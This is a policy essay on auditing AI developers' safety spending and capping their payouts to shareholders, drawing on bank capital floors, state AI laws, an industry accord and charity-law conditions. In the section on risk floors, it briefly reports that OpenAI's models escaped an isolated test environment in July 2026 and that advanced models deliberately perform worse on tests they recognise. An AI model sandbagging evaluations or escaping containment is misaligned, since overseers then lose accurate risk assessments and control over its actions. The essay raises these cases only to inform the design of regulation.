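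But no prospectus or annual report from these five groups is known to list safety spending separately. Anthropic's three main cost lines are the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work could fall under at least the first two. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats computing as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving customers.

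Anthropic can report a public-purpose cost separately when it matters to the results. According to the amended prospectus, matching employees' donations cost $2.0bn in the third quarter, none of it in cash. Without this charge, the quarter's operating loss of $567m would have been a profit of about $1.4bn. A safety budget in the billions would be just as relevant to investors, and to anyone checking whether the company had met a spending floor.

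A spending figure that a company publishes voluntarily isn't much help unless the company defines what it covers. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) announced that it had spent more than $13bn on "safety and security" since 2016. The total presumably included a lot of content moderation and ordinary security, so nobody could use it to judge how much the company spent on preventing catastrophic harm from AI.

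### How to check safety spending

The law would have to define a figure, and the company would have to keep records of it, before an auditor could test it.

**A standard definition** of safety spending comes first. It has to list the work that qualifies and also set the price of computing, because short-term capacity can cost much more than capacity on longer contracts. Suppose a safety team uses 200 million chip-hours a year, and the developer pays $2 an hour for some of its capacity and $5 for the rest. The developer could report safety spending of $400m or $1bn for the same work, depending on which chips it assigned to the team. Charging every team the company-wide average price would remove that choice.

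The definition should also count computing when the team uses it, not when the company buys or promises it. Under such a rule, the shortfall between the computing OpenAI promised its superalignment team and what the team used would have shown up within months.

A developer could also keep a **separate account** for safety spending, with its own codes for salaries, computing and outside contracts. Ofwat already requires water companies to publish similar regulatory accounts, which divide their costs between activities such as supplying water and treating sewage. Shared costs, such as rent and administration, need a fixed formula. If 400 of 5,000 employees work on safety, the account could include at most 8% of those costs. Payments to shareholders for safety services would count as safety spending only up to the market price.

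**Time and computing records** have to support the accounts. A large computing cluster already logs who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The developer would need to label each job's purpose before it starts, since it is much easier to find a safety purpose for an experiment after seeing the results. Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety's share of research computing covered a single week, so it gives only a rough idea of what full records would show.

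Staff time is harder to record. US defence contractors have to record their employees' hours for each contract, and government auditors sometimes arrive unannounced to ask people what they are working on. Researchers at an AI company would probably hate this. Recording time weekly instead of hourly would be good enough for a spending floor and much less annoying.

**An outside auditor** tests the records by checking a random sample of jobs. Suppose the developer claims $1.5bn of safety computing, and the auditor picks 400 jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its cost. If 60 of them are ordinary capability research, the best estimate is that 15% of the claim, or $225m, is wrong. The true figure is 95% likely to be between about $170m and $280m. That is accurate enough to correct the claim, as long as the auditor can tell safety work from capability research. The audit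 team therefore needs machine learning engineers as well as accountants.

The ordinary audit of a company's accounts would not be enough. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. At the example developer that would be about $250m, or 8% of its $3bn safety budget. The auditor could approve the accounts as a whole even if the safety figure was wrong by almost that much. The safety account needs its own audit with a lower threshold.

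A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one. The supervisor could instead appoint the auditor, bill the developer, and change auditors every few years.

The supervisor should be able to check the auditor's work by seeing the job logs, interviewing staff and reading contracts with owners. It should also compare the developer's records with its suppliers' invoices. If a developer reports spending $20bn on computing, including $1.5bn for safety, the reported safety share is 7.5%. If the suppliers' invoices total $24bn, the developer has left $4bn of computing out of its accounts, and the true share is 6.25%.

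Developers will object that such records reveal their research plans. Mehta proposes standard reports on AI risks that would not require developers to disclose trade secrets. He compares them to the templates for banks' public risk reports, which standardise what a bank reports but not how it manages its risks. For safety spending, the supervisor could see the details while the public sees only totals. Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But evaluators who test models won't necessarily check the accounts, so the law would have to assign someone to do that.

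**Protection for whistleblowers** is the last step, because records can be false in ways that only insiders know about. The hardest case to detect would be a manager telling researchers to label a capability experiment as safety work. Private companies have unusual power over staff who might report this. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after the press reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. A private company can also decide which staff may sell in a tender offer. The law should forbid developers from cancelling people's shares or excluding them from a tender offer because they reported a false safety figure.

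Listing reduces this hold, because staff can eventually sell their shares on the stock exchange. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal. People who report securities fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. If a listed developer had to include safety spending in its annual report, someone who reported a deliberate misstatement of that figure could qualify for such an award.

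### How banks lowered their own risk weights

Banking shows the risk of letting companies calculate the figures that limit them. Since the 2000s, regulators have allowed many large banks to use their own models to estimate their risk weights, and lower weights can let a bank pay dividends without raising new capital.

Researchers have found good evidence that banks took advantage of this. Plosser and Santos compared the risks that US banks reported for corporate loans they had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks and found that borrowers whose loans fell under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the models predicted. The banks had charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that loan officers knew about risk the models didn't capture.

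Banks have different data and can honestly disagree, so not all of the variation comes from gaming. But the differences are large. In 2013 the Basel Committee had banks assess the same hypothetical loans and found that the choice of model could move a typical ratio of 10% by up to two percentage points in either direction.

The committee responded in 2017 by agreeing on an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard weights, however low the bank's own estimate. Suppose a bank has $5bn of common equity, and its risk-weighted assets are $100bn under the standard weights and $50bn under its own models.

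| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Common equity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's own models | $50bn | 10.0% |
| Output floor | $72.5bn | 6.9% |
| Standard weights | $100bn | 5.0% |

The bank could pay out as much as it liked under its own models, but the floor puts it just inside its buffer, so it has to keep 40% of its earnings. Banks have had a long time to prepare for the floor, which the European Union began applying only in 2025, at 50%, and plans to raise to 72.5% in 2030.

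The same method could limit how far an AI developer's own risk assessment reduces the reserve it must hold. Suppose a standard table requires the example developer to hold $12bn, but the developer calculates that its models are safe enough for $6bn. A floor of 72.5% of the standard figure would set the requirement at $8.7bn. The developer's $7.5bn reserve would then be 86% full, and it could pay out 60% of its earnings, or $3bn. Under its own calculation, its payouts would not be limited.

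A spending floor gives the developer an incentive to overstate its safety spending rather than understate it, so the rule would need a ceiling. If the standard definition gave $2bn of safety spending and the developer's own method gave $3bn, the supervisor could accept at most $2bn ÷ 0.725, or $2.76bn.

Mehta's framework has similar remedies for developers that understate their models' risk. Standard factor tables would give the same score to models with the same tools and access. Double disclosure would let outsiders compare a developer's own figure with the standard one, and audit rights would let the supervisor investigate a large gap. Mehta also sets a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models, so that a developer can't cut a model's risk score to almost nothing by keeping it in an isolated test environment. This minimum looks sensible after OpenAI's models escaped from such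 an environment in July 2026.

These remedies are only as good as the standard table. Banking regulators based theirs on decades of loan defaults, but AI has almost no comparable record. A floor can also weaken the reward for real improvements. Once the example developer's requirement fell to $8.7bn, making its model safer would not reduce it further. Mehta also cites evidence that advanced models can deliberately perform worse on tests they recognise, so a company could report a wrong score, and an auditor could confirm it, without either being dishonest.

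### What state laws would reach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together have revenue of more than $500m a year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The act does not require an outside audit, a minimum budget or disclosure of payouts.

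It could still make a spending promise enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own published plan can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation. If the developer promised in its plan to spend 10% of its research budget on safety, breaking that promise would presumably be a violation. But the developer doesn't have to include such a promise, and it can change the plan if it publishes its reasons. A $1m penalty is also tiny compared with the $7bn the example developer would save by missing a one-third floor.

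The act's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might not cover an accountant who noticed false entries in the safety account. California's general employment law protects any worker who reports a suspected breach of the law, so the accountant would be better protected if the law required safety accounts.

Illinois has turned to outside audits of large developers' safety practices. The auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures. This would also help a financial supervisor, because a developer can't properly claim the cost of a test that never took place. But safety auditors would not normally calculate what the work cost, trace the computing it used or examine payments to shareholders, so a developer could pass with a small safety budget and a large dividend.

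A state could check safety spending by adding the safety account to an audit it already requires, since the auditor would already be inside the company and would know which safety work had been done. Payouts would be harder to cover. A state audit of an AI unit would not normally extend to Alphabet's buybacks or Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and a state that tried to limit payouts by companies incorporated elsewhere, mostly in Delaware, could expect a court challenge. Payout limits therefore seem better suited to federal law, while states could do much of the checking of safety spending.

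## Enforcing the limits

Enforcing a payout limit or a spending floor requires that somebody has the right to act against the developer, and that the developer can't amend the rule or move out of its reach. Company, contract and charity law each provide part of this. But none clearly lets anyone stop an otherwise lawful dividend because a developer has neglected safety, so a legislature would probably need to pass a new statute or attach conditions to public money.

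### Company law

Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, already limits dividends. A company may pay them from its surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and its stated capital (often a tiny sum based on the nominal value of its shares). If the example developer had assets of $90bn, debts of $70bn and stated capital of $1m, it could pay out almost $20bn, four times its earnings, and could use its safety reserve to do so. Damage from a future disaster does not normally count as a debt.

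Directors can also value the company's assets at their current worth instead of their book value, as Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in a 1997 case about a supermarket chain's buyback. A developer with a large accumulated deficit but a very high market value could therefore probably show a surplus. Even without a surplus, a company can generally pay dividends from its profits for the current or previous year.

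For six years after an unlawful dividend or buyback, directors who wilfully or negligently approved it are personally liable for the full amount plus interest. The company's charter cannot waive this liability. But directors have a defence if they relied in good faith on the company's accounts or on experts. Even without a defence, few could repay $2bn. The right to sue belongs to the company, whose board approved the payment, or to its creditors once it is insolvent or dissolved.

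Creditors can also sometimes recover a payout from shareholders if it left the company insolvent. Existing lenders usually have a stronger claim than people harmed years later, and a federal exemption for securities payments often protects shareholders who sold in a buyback.

The public cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its stated purpose. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can. At a listed company, the threshold is $2m worth of shares if that is less than 2%. OpenAI was valued at about $500bn in October 2025, so 2% was worth $10bn. At Anthropic's offer price, $2m was about 24,100 shares, so many employees could probably qualify.

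They would still struggle to win. Courts generally accept a board's decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board could easily defend a $2bn dividend at a company that spends $3bn a year on safety. Shareholders can also vote to drop the public purpose altogether, by a simple majority unless the charter requires a larger one.

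### Contracts and the White House accord

A developer could write a payout limit into its charter, and a shareholder could then ask a court to block a payment that exceeded it. But the board and a majority of the voting shares can usually amend a charter. Investor agreements can also be changed if everyone who can enforce them would gain from the change. OpenAI dropped its profit cap once the company and its investors wanted ordinary shares.

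Lenders have more reason to enforce a limit. Many loans to riskier companies restrict dividends, often to about half the profits earned since the loan began, and a lender can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the terms. However, lenders want their money back, and they may waive the limit for a fee. A loan could instead carry a higher interest rate if the borrower missed a safety target. The Italian energy company Enel had to pay another quarter of a percentage point on some bonds after missing a climate target. The same increase on $10bn of debt would cost a developer only $25m a year.

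A contract would be harder to undo if an independent charity were a party to it and had to approve any amendment. The charity would need its own money for lawyers and a clear right to sue.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, has no such enforcer. The signatories were President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

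- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, and no part of it is known to cover payouts or budgets. A signatory could still comply if it paid a large dividend and did not increase its safety spending.

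The accord may have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely told investors or customers that it followed the accord, they or a regulator might be able to take legal action against it for misleading them. A company could also help enforce a payout rule by requiring the board committee's approval for every dividend.

### Charity law

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. Delaware's reviewed the plan for more than a year before issuing a "Statement of No Objection", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return, OpenAI accepted conditions:

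- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors.
- The corporation puts safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit keeps access to its research and other resources, as Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product.
- At least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the corporation's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI had a year to arrange this.
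- Members of the nonprofit's board meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people from the corporation do so every quarter. The offices also get 21 days' notice of any restriction of the nonprofit's powers, according to *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these conditions. They have said they are ready to, according to the *November Update* from Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, welcomed a condition requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

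None of these conditions is known to set a minimum safety budget or limit payouts. An attorney general who wanted to stop a dividend would have to argue that paying it was really a safety decision or would harm the charity. The second argument would be awkward because the OpenAI Foundation would receive about $520m of a $2bn dividend.

The conditions also depend on the nonprofit using its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's power to stop a release is still substantial, since a delay could cost OpenAI far more than most fines. But charity law provides this leverage only over developers that a charity controls, which excludes Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

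### A licence and a supervisor

A statute could require every large developer to hold a licence and make the payout limit a condition of that licence. A supervisor could then demand accounts, block a payment, fine the company or suspend its licence. Parliament gave Ofwat similar powers over water companies.

The law would have to define which developers need a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for choosing companies by their size rather than models by the computing power used to train them. A computing threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in September 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power to meet the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

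They suggest, as an illustration, covering anyone who spent more than $1bn on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The example developer spends 30 times that, while start-ups would be exempt. They estimate that there are five to ten leading US developers, so a small supervisor could oversee them all.

This test suits financial rules well because a supervisor needs to know the research budget anyway. But it doesn't determine how large each reserve should be. If that depends on how dangerous a company's models are, the supervisor still has to assess the models.

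Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that regulating developers only once they find a dangerous property in a model gives them a reason not to look for one. A payout rule could create the same problem. If discovering a new danger raised the example developer's requirement from $12bn to $21bn, its payout limit would drop from $2bn to $1bn. The law could reduce this incentive by allowing a developer a year to build up the larger reserve if it reports the danger promptly. It could also penalise concealment heavily.

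A company threshold would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if such models spread widely, their approach would still be necessary but might not be enough. They don't propose a payout limit and take no position on how strict the rules for covered companies should be.

### An industry body under government supervision

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Brokers must join FINRA and fund it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals. For AI, Thomas would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include every leading US developer except xAI.

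Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency with the final say. The body could then require members to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. It could fine a developer that released a model in breach of its rules, suspend the model or, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating.

The body could change technical rules quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could similarly update its definition of safety spending without waiting for Congress. It could also pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who can tell safety research from capability research.

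Large brokers that hold customers' money and securities need FINRA's written approval to withdraw more than 10% of their spare capital within 35 days, and dividends count towards that limit. An AI body could apply the same rule to money above a developer's required reserve. This would stop a company from withdrawing all its spare funds just before a new model raised the requirement.

The main danger is that developers would write weak rules. Thomas expects the body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. If they chose a minimum of 5% of revenue, the example developer would owe $3bn, which is what it already spends. Thomas would add independent directors, protect whistleblowers and let the agency overrule the body. He thinks developers already influence policy through private lobbying and that an open process would be better.

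That is plausible for testing methods, where the companies know most. The spending minimum and payout limit seem better left to Congress or the agency, because every member would save money by keeping them weak.

### What the European Union could order

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For the example developer, the maximum would be $1.8bn.

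None of these powers lets the Commission block a dividend or set a percentage for safety spending, but it could still influence a developer's budget. If a developer's safety team were too small to assess its models properly, the Commission could treat this as evidence that the developer was failing in its duties. The developer could respond by hiring more people or limiting what its models can do.

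The Act also lets the Commission make a developer's own promises to reduce a serious risk legally binding. If a developer promised in talks with the Commission to use a certain amount of computing for safety work, the Commission could probably hold it to that amount, but the developer would have to offer it first.

### Conditions on public money

A government can also limit payouts by companies that take its money. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 forbids chip companies from spending their subsidies on dividends or buybacks. A company can easily get around this if it would have built the subsidised factory anyway, because the subsidy frees up its own money for buybacks. The Commerce Department therefore favoured applicants that promised to limit all buybacks, including those funded with their own money, and Intel agreed to forgo buybacks for five years, with some exceptions. Airlines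 that took federal payroll aid during the pandemic had to stop all dividends and buybacks until the end of September 2022.

In January 2026, President Trump tried to apply such limits to weapons makers. His executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), declares that underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back shares until they deliver a superior product on time and on budget. Contractors count as underperforming if, for instance, they produce too slowly or invest too little in capacity.

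Under the order, the defence secretary first identifies underperforming contractors that have made payouts and notifies them. A contractor then has 15 days to submit a board-approved plan for improvement. If the plan is inadequate, the secretary can use existing contract remedies and emergency production powers. The order also told the secretary to add a ban on payouts during periods of underperformance to future contracts, and to link executives' bonuses to deliveries instead of short-term financial results.

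Lawyers quickly pointed out that it was unclear whether the order covers only large contractors (Mondaq, *Defense Contractors Face Ban On Stock Buybacks And Dividends*). By February 6, the Pentagon had finished its initial reviews, but it told executives that a longer review would come before any finding against a company (The War Zone, *Pentagon Is Making A Naughty Or Nice List Of Defense Contractors*). A few days later, it was still working on the contract clauses (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks to Formalize Trump’s Threats on Contractor Pay*, 2026). No final list of underperforming contractors appears to have followed.

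The threat may have worked anyway. KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies* reports that Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics together spent 36% less on dividends and buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But the figure covers only one quarter and comes from the staff of two senators who want to put the order into law. Companies also often change their buybacks for other reasons.

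Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* describes a stricter version that a Senate committee included in its annual defence bill. From mid-2027, the Pentagon could buy only from companies that agreed to make no payouts, however well they performed. It could waive the ban for a company with an approved plan to invest in things like factories, research or training. Spending that the government reimburses would not count. A company that broke its agreement could lose its waiver or have its payments suspended.

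The Aerospace Industries Association objected that the Senate measure restricting defense contractors' stock buybacks would discourage investment and keep new companies out of the market (Jamison, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that more than three dozen trade groups asked Congress in November to drop the measure, and that the House version of the defense bill does not contain it.

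The waiver would be a good model for AI. A government could refuse to buy from developers that make payouts unless it has approved their plans for new safety spending. As in a cash lock-up, the company would have to justify a payout before making it. However, a developer that earned 1% of its revenue, or $600m, from the government might prefer to give up the contracts. Lockheed Martin can't easily refuse the US government's terms because it gets most of its revenue from the government.

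### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the example developer pays its owners $2bn more than its limit allows. If the owners would otherwise have received the money two years later, they gain two years' use of it, worth about $440m at the rates assumed earlier (15% in the business and 4% in the reserve). If a disaster or bankruptcy would otherwise have used up the money, they gain the whole $2bn.

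Ofwat fined Thames Water about 11% of the dividends it had faulted. The same rate applied to $2bn would give a fine of about $220m, which is too small to deter a violation. Even the EU's maximum fine for AI Act violations, $1.8bn, would be less than the $2bn involved.

The fine also has to account for the chance that nobody detects the payout. To remove the expected profit, it must be at least *G* ÷ *p*, where *G* is the owners' gain and *p* is the chance of detection. A clawback, which makes owners return the money, lowers the minimum fine to *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. The table assumes that the owners gain the full $2bn and bear the whole fine.

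| Chance of detection | Fine needed without a clawback | Fine needed with a clawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $4bn | $2bn |
| 80% | $2.5bn | $0.5bn |
| 100% | $2bn | none |

A clawback alone is not enough unless detection is certain, because owners keep the money if they are not caught and only have to return it if they are. It also returns the money to the company, when victims may need it, while a fine on a bankrupt company may never be paid.

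Recovering an unlawful $2bn payout from a listed company's shareholders would be slow, since many would have received small sums in good faith and some would have sold their shares. The law could instead allow recovery only from directors, executives and holders of more than, say, 5% of the shares. Founders with large holdings would have a strong reason to check that a payout was lawful.

A **payout ban** is easier to enforce. Suppose the developer could otherwise pay out $2bn a year, and pays the blocked money when the ban ends. A one-year ban costs its owners about $220m in lost returns, half of the $440m they gained by taking $2bn two years early. A two-year ban costs them about $660m, because it delays the first payment by two years and the second by one. That is more than they gained, so a two-year ban is long enough if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the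 ban has to cost at least $880m, so it would have to last three years.

Unlike a fine, a ban on payouts takes no cash away from safety work. But it has little effect on a company that doesn't plan to pay dividends again. The supervisor could instead bar that company's responsible directors from the industry or stop its executives from selling their shares.

Another option is a fine in shares, which the legal scholar John Coffee proposed in 1981. The company issues new shares to a public fund, so existing shareholders lose value but the company keeps its cash. If the example developer were worth $200bn, a $2bn fine would require about one new share for every 99 existing ones. The fund could later sell the shares and spend the proceeds on independent safety research.

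The best protection is still to stop an improper payment before it is made. The law could require a certificate from the supervisor for any payout above a fixed sum, and void any such payout made without one.

### Relocation, affiliates and changes of government

A developer can avoid one state's company law by moving its legal home to another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. Federal law could prevent this by covering every company that trains or sells advanced models in the United States, wherever its legal home is. A developer that left the country would have to give up American customers and data centres. Anthropic, for example, has computing commitments that run to 2045.

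The rule wouldn't apply to a foreign rival that doesn't sell in the United States, or to one that publishes its model for anyone to download, since a government can do little to keep the files out. The payout limit would disadvantage American developers only slightly against such rivals, because it mainly delays money for owners. A one-third spending floor would disadvantage them much more.

Companies could also split their research among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The example developer could divide its $30bn budget among 31 companies, each spending about $970m. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as a single company in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. The split would also be obvious, because there are so few leading developers.

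Payments to affiliates are harder to catch. Suppose the developer moves its patents to a company its founder owns, then pays that company $3bn a year to use them. The founder receives $3bn without a dividend, and the developer's earnings drop from $5bn to $2bn. The group's accounts would cancel out a fee paid to a subsidiary, but not one paid to a company outside the group.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal AI bill, defines affiliates by control, including control through an intermediary. This should cover a founder's other company if the founder also controls the developer, but it might miss a large supplier with a minority stake. US banking law has a clearer test, which treats anyone with 25% of a class of voting shares as having control. A payout rule could cover both affiliates and large non-voting investors, such as Amazon and Google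 in Anthropic, and count every payment to them as a payout unless the developer shows that the price was fair.

Careful drafting cannot fully protect a rule from a change of government. A president can revoke an executive order in a day. The Senate's defence provision would expire in 2031 even if it passed, and the bill's future was uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Contracts can change too. When the government took about a tenth of Intel's shares in 2025, it dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2bn of subsidies it had already paid. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI hold elected office, and their successors may care less about the conditions.

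A statute is harder to reverse than any of these. Funding the supervisor through industry fees, as Thomas proposes, would stop Congress from weakening the supervisor through the annual budget. An outside trustee could hold the reserves on terms that would still apply to money already set aside if Congress repealed the law. A later Congress might try to release that money, but it would have to do so openly.

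A government could also misuse a payout limit to punish a developer it dislikes. The defence order makes this easy, because the secretary decides whether a contractor produces fast enough or invests enough. A fixed formula and a quick appeal to a court would give officials much less freedom to punish a developer this way. They would still have some freedom through the rating of each model's risk, so the developer should be able to appeal against the rating as well.
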